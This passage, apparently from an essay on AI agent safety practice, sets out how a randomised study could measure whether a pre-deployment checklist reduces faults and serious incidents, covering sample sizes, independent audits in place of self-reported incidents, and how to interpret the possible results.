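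Suppose teams without the checklist fix an average of 5 faults and teams with it fix 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. A trial with about 30 teams in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few large companies, or a university with industry partners, could manage a study of that size.

The second stage is much harder because incidents are rare. If 10% of agents had a serious incident in their first year and the checklist halved that, the researchers would need about 435 agents in each group for the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut incidents by only a fifth, they would need about 3,200. They would need even more if several agents came from one organisation, because such agents tend to share weaknesses. A regulator or a large insurer could study that many agents by introducing the checklist to organisations in random order, as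 the Norwegian hospitals did with their specialties.

Researchers can't measure a checklist's effect by counting the incidents that organisations report. A checklist that improves logging and appeals will reveal more errors, so the reported rate could rise while the actual harm falls. Outside auditors would have to re-examine a random sample of cases from every agent, using the same method for agents deployed with and without the checklist.

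If the checklist group fixed no more faults than the group given equal time without a checklist, teams would do better to spend those hours on ordinary review or testing. If it fixed more faults but had just as many incidents, teams using the checklist would be catching faults that seldom cause harm, or missing the ones that do. If it fixed more faults and had fewer incidents, that would be the first strong evidence that the checklist is worth the time it takes, and records of how teams used it would help show which parts to keep.
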